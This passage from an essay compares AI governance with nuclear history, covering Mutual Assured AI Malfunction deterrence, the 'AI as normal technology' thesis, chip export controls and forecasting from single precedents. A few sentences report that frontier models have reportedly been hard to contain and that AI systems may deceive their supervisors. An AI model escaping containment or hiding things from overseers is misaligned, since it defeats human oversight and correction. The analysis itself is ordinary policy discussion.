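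The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang also treat advanced AI as a strategic weapon, but they think racing to build it would be dangerous. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a country controlling AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all thinking tasks could dominate the others, and that a country that lost control of it could endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded, by secretly spoiling the training or physically damaging the equipment. The three call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still strike back.

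*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes two other parts of the strategy. The United States should use AI to become more competitive, and it should keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors by controlling chips and protecting model weights.

Critics doubt that the deterrence would work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out what deterrence needs to succeed, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that the plan falls short. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether countries could reliably see how far their rivals had got. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticized the plan with two colleagues at the research organization RAND, argues that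 neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons.

These weaknesses make one another worse. Let B be what a country would gain from superintelligence, C what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, and q the chance that the rival notices in time and succeeds. The country is better off not trying if:

q × C > (1 − q) × B, or equivalently q > B ÷ (B + C)

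If the gain is twice the loss, q must be above 67% for deterrence to work. A rival with an 80% chance of noticing and then an 80% chance of striking successfully has a q of 64%, which is not enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, q must be above 91%. The more superintelligence is worth, the harder it is to deter anyone from building it, although the rival would also be more willing to strike.

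Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into a stable arrangement. This is a fair reply, because rejecting the plan does not stop rivals from feeling threatened. But a country would still have to notice how fast a rival was progressing. METR could only roughly estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside, unless it had a spy as well placed as Klaus Fuchs.

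### AI as a general technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) made the best-known case for the other view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat it. They reject treating AI as "a separate species".

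The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on invention, product development and adoption happening at different speeds. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, gives the language model as an example of an invention and a code editor built on it as an example of a product. In the adoption stage, people start using the product and adapt to it.

Suppose a new ability takes one year to develop, two years to turn into reliable products and twelve years to spread through most companies. Making the first stage ten times faster would shorten the total only from 15 years to 14.1, because adoption takes up most of that time.

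Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a division of labour between people and advanced AI. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", a phrase Stephens quotes in a post about their essay. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy and to rely mostly on resilience against catastrophic risks. Resilience means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents, for example by fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

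AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recommends working through existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. It also rejects the nuclear comparison on strategic grounds, because even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article concedes that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead.

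Much of the dispute between the two camps depends on that concession. If a lead in AI remains a matter of degree, a country six months behind is only somewhat worse off and has little reason to risk a war. But the same delay could leave it behind for good if a lead can suddenly become permanent.

AI now speeds up its own development, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with the general-technology view. By METR's measure, models can also handle far longer tasks than they could when Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. A model that writes software and plans work might shorten the later stages by building products and helping companies adopt them. In theoretical computer science, researchers have needed little more than a subscription to adopt AI, and submissions to the STOC conference doubled in a year.

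The published replies make a similar case, though not always with good arguments. *AI is not normal technology*, which by its own account repeats much of an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests that the essay it answers is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

Narayanan responds to the rising scores by arguing that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. OpenAI's figures give him some support, since its agents do much worse on its researchers' everyday requests than METR's tests would suggest. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that readers who now agreed with them because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model should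 not refute that view either.

This makes the view hard to test. The guide describes it as "almost tautological", and because it fits every possible model, a government cannot use it to predict the next three years. The prediction about slow adoption is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

### Copies, companies and agents

Both comparisons break down in places, and early computers often fall between the bomb and the frontier model.

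| | Atomic bomb | Early computer | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What others can copy | The design, but not the fissile material | The design, but each machine takes years to build | The weights, but not the chips that run them |
| Who led the work | Government | Government at first, then companies | Companies |
| Who chooses the steps | People | People, in advance | Often the model |

The most common objection to nuclear-style controls on AI is that software can be copied. According to AI Frontiers' article on non-proliferation, the nuclear system works like an export cartel, in which a few countries control materials that others cannot get without them. Software depends on no such material, because people can copy it indefinitely, and companies profit from spreading it. The closest equivalent is advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines from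 one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Export controls can therefore slow the spread of AI but cannot stop it.

The argument is right about model weights, but copying a model doesn't give a thief all of its power. If a company has enough chips to run 100,000 agents at once, a thief with the same weights and 1% of the chips can run only 1,000. That hundredfold difference could decide a race between countries, but a small group that wants advice on a weapon needs only one copy. Controlling chips is therefore more like controlling uranium when the threat is a rival country than when it is a small group.

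Supporters of chip controls accept some limits to the comparison. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nothing in nuclear history matches the release of a model's weights. Sharing the design of an early computer doesn't match it either, since people who had the Princeton design still had to build the machine.

In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project most in its political economy. In his *Financial Times* column, he cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race from 1940 to 1996, or nearly $100 billion a year. Much of the money went to private contractors, who had their own reasons to keep Washington alarmed, but the government was in charge. AI came out of companies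 that ran search engines and sold advertising, and it now depends on Wall Street. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of danger, people suspect them of wanting rules that protect their business.

An opinion article in the South China Morning Post describes the US government as the owner of the Manhattan Project but a "mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission. This is partly right, since Los Alamos runs a model that OpenAI built. But the government has more power than a tenant usually does. In June 2026, it made Anthropic withdraw two models within days of their release.

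Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The comparison is loose, because the harm from releasing a model depends on what its users do with it, but it is still useful, because in both cases one person can make a decision that affects millions.

Unlike a bomb or ENIAC, an AI agent can choose what to do next, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly had trouble containing their strongest models. This complicates deterrence. A country has an extra reason for caution because its own superintelligence could harm it. But a government that had lost control of its AI could not stop it in response to a threat, so the threat would not work.

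The general-technology view has a different difficulty here. Narayanan and Kapoor's division of labour depends on people being able to supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the work and may hide things from them. Electrical engineers had to prevent accidents, but they did not have to guard against deception by their machines. The history of electricity therefore offers little help in judging whether people can supervise such systems, and experiments on AI are needed to find out.

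### Reasoning from one case

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people who fear superintelligence keep working on it. Tallarita looks for the answer in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, because the bomb is "perhaps the only precedent". Tallarita finds the physicists' reasons for building the bomb "eerily similar" to those of today's developers, and concludes that people are extremely likely to build superintelligence if it is feasible.

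One precedent cannot support such a confident forecast. An old rule of probability, due to the mathematician Laplace, applies to someone who starts with no idea how common an outcome is. If it occurred in s out of n similar cases, the chance that it will occur in the next one is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, one case out of one gives a probability of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. Reaching 95% would take 18 cases out of 18. Tallarita also argues from the similar motives, which adds some support. But Rhodes wrote about people who did build the weapon. A study of restraint might begin with President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up American biological weapons.

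Scholars of the nuclear precedent recognize these problems. Hatz cites Ord, who points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe, who warn about relying on a single case and a possibly biased record. Los Alamos's account of the Super is biased in this way, because the laboratory had reason to blame its delays on a lack of computers.

Researchers have also drawn contrasting lessons from the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe are more struck by how seriously governments considered such a radical idea, and think this history widens the range of proposals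 worth discussing for AI.

Historians also criticize people's reasons for choosing a particular comparison. Tooze describes a pattern in which people start out uncertain, turn to history and settle on a story with a reassuring end. In his account, they talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima, and so underestimate how new their situation is. Martin and Halina think people who invoke the project are relying on its reputation for success. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* lists calls for similar projects outside AI, on cancer, AIDS and solar power. Martin and Halina add that the project succeeded only at making bombs. A group of its physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and warned of an arms race, but they could not prevent either.

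Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence and because we can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to use history to find questions, but not to estimate probabilities.

Studying more cases would improve estimates of the probabilities, much as including the French and Chinese programmes gives a more accurate picture of how much computers mattered to the hydrogen bomb than American records alone.
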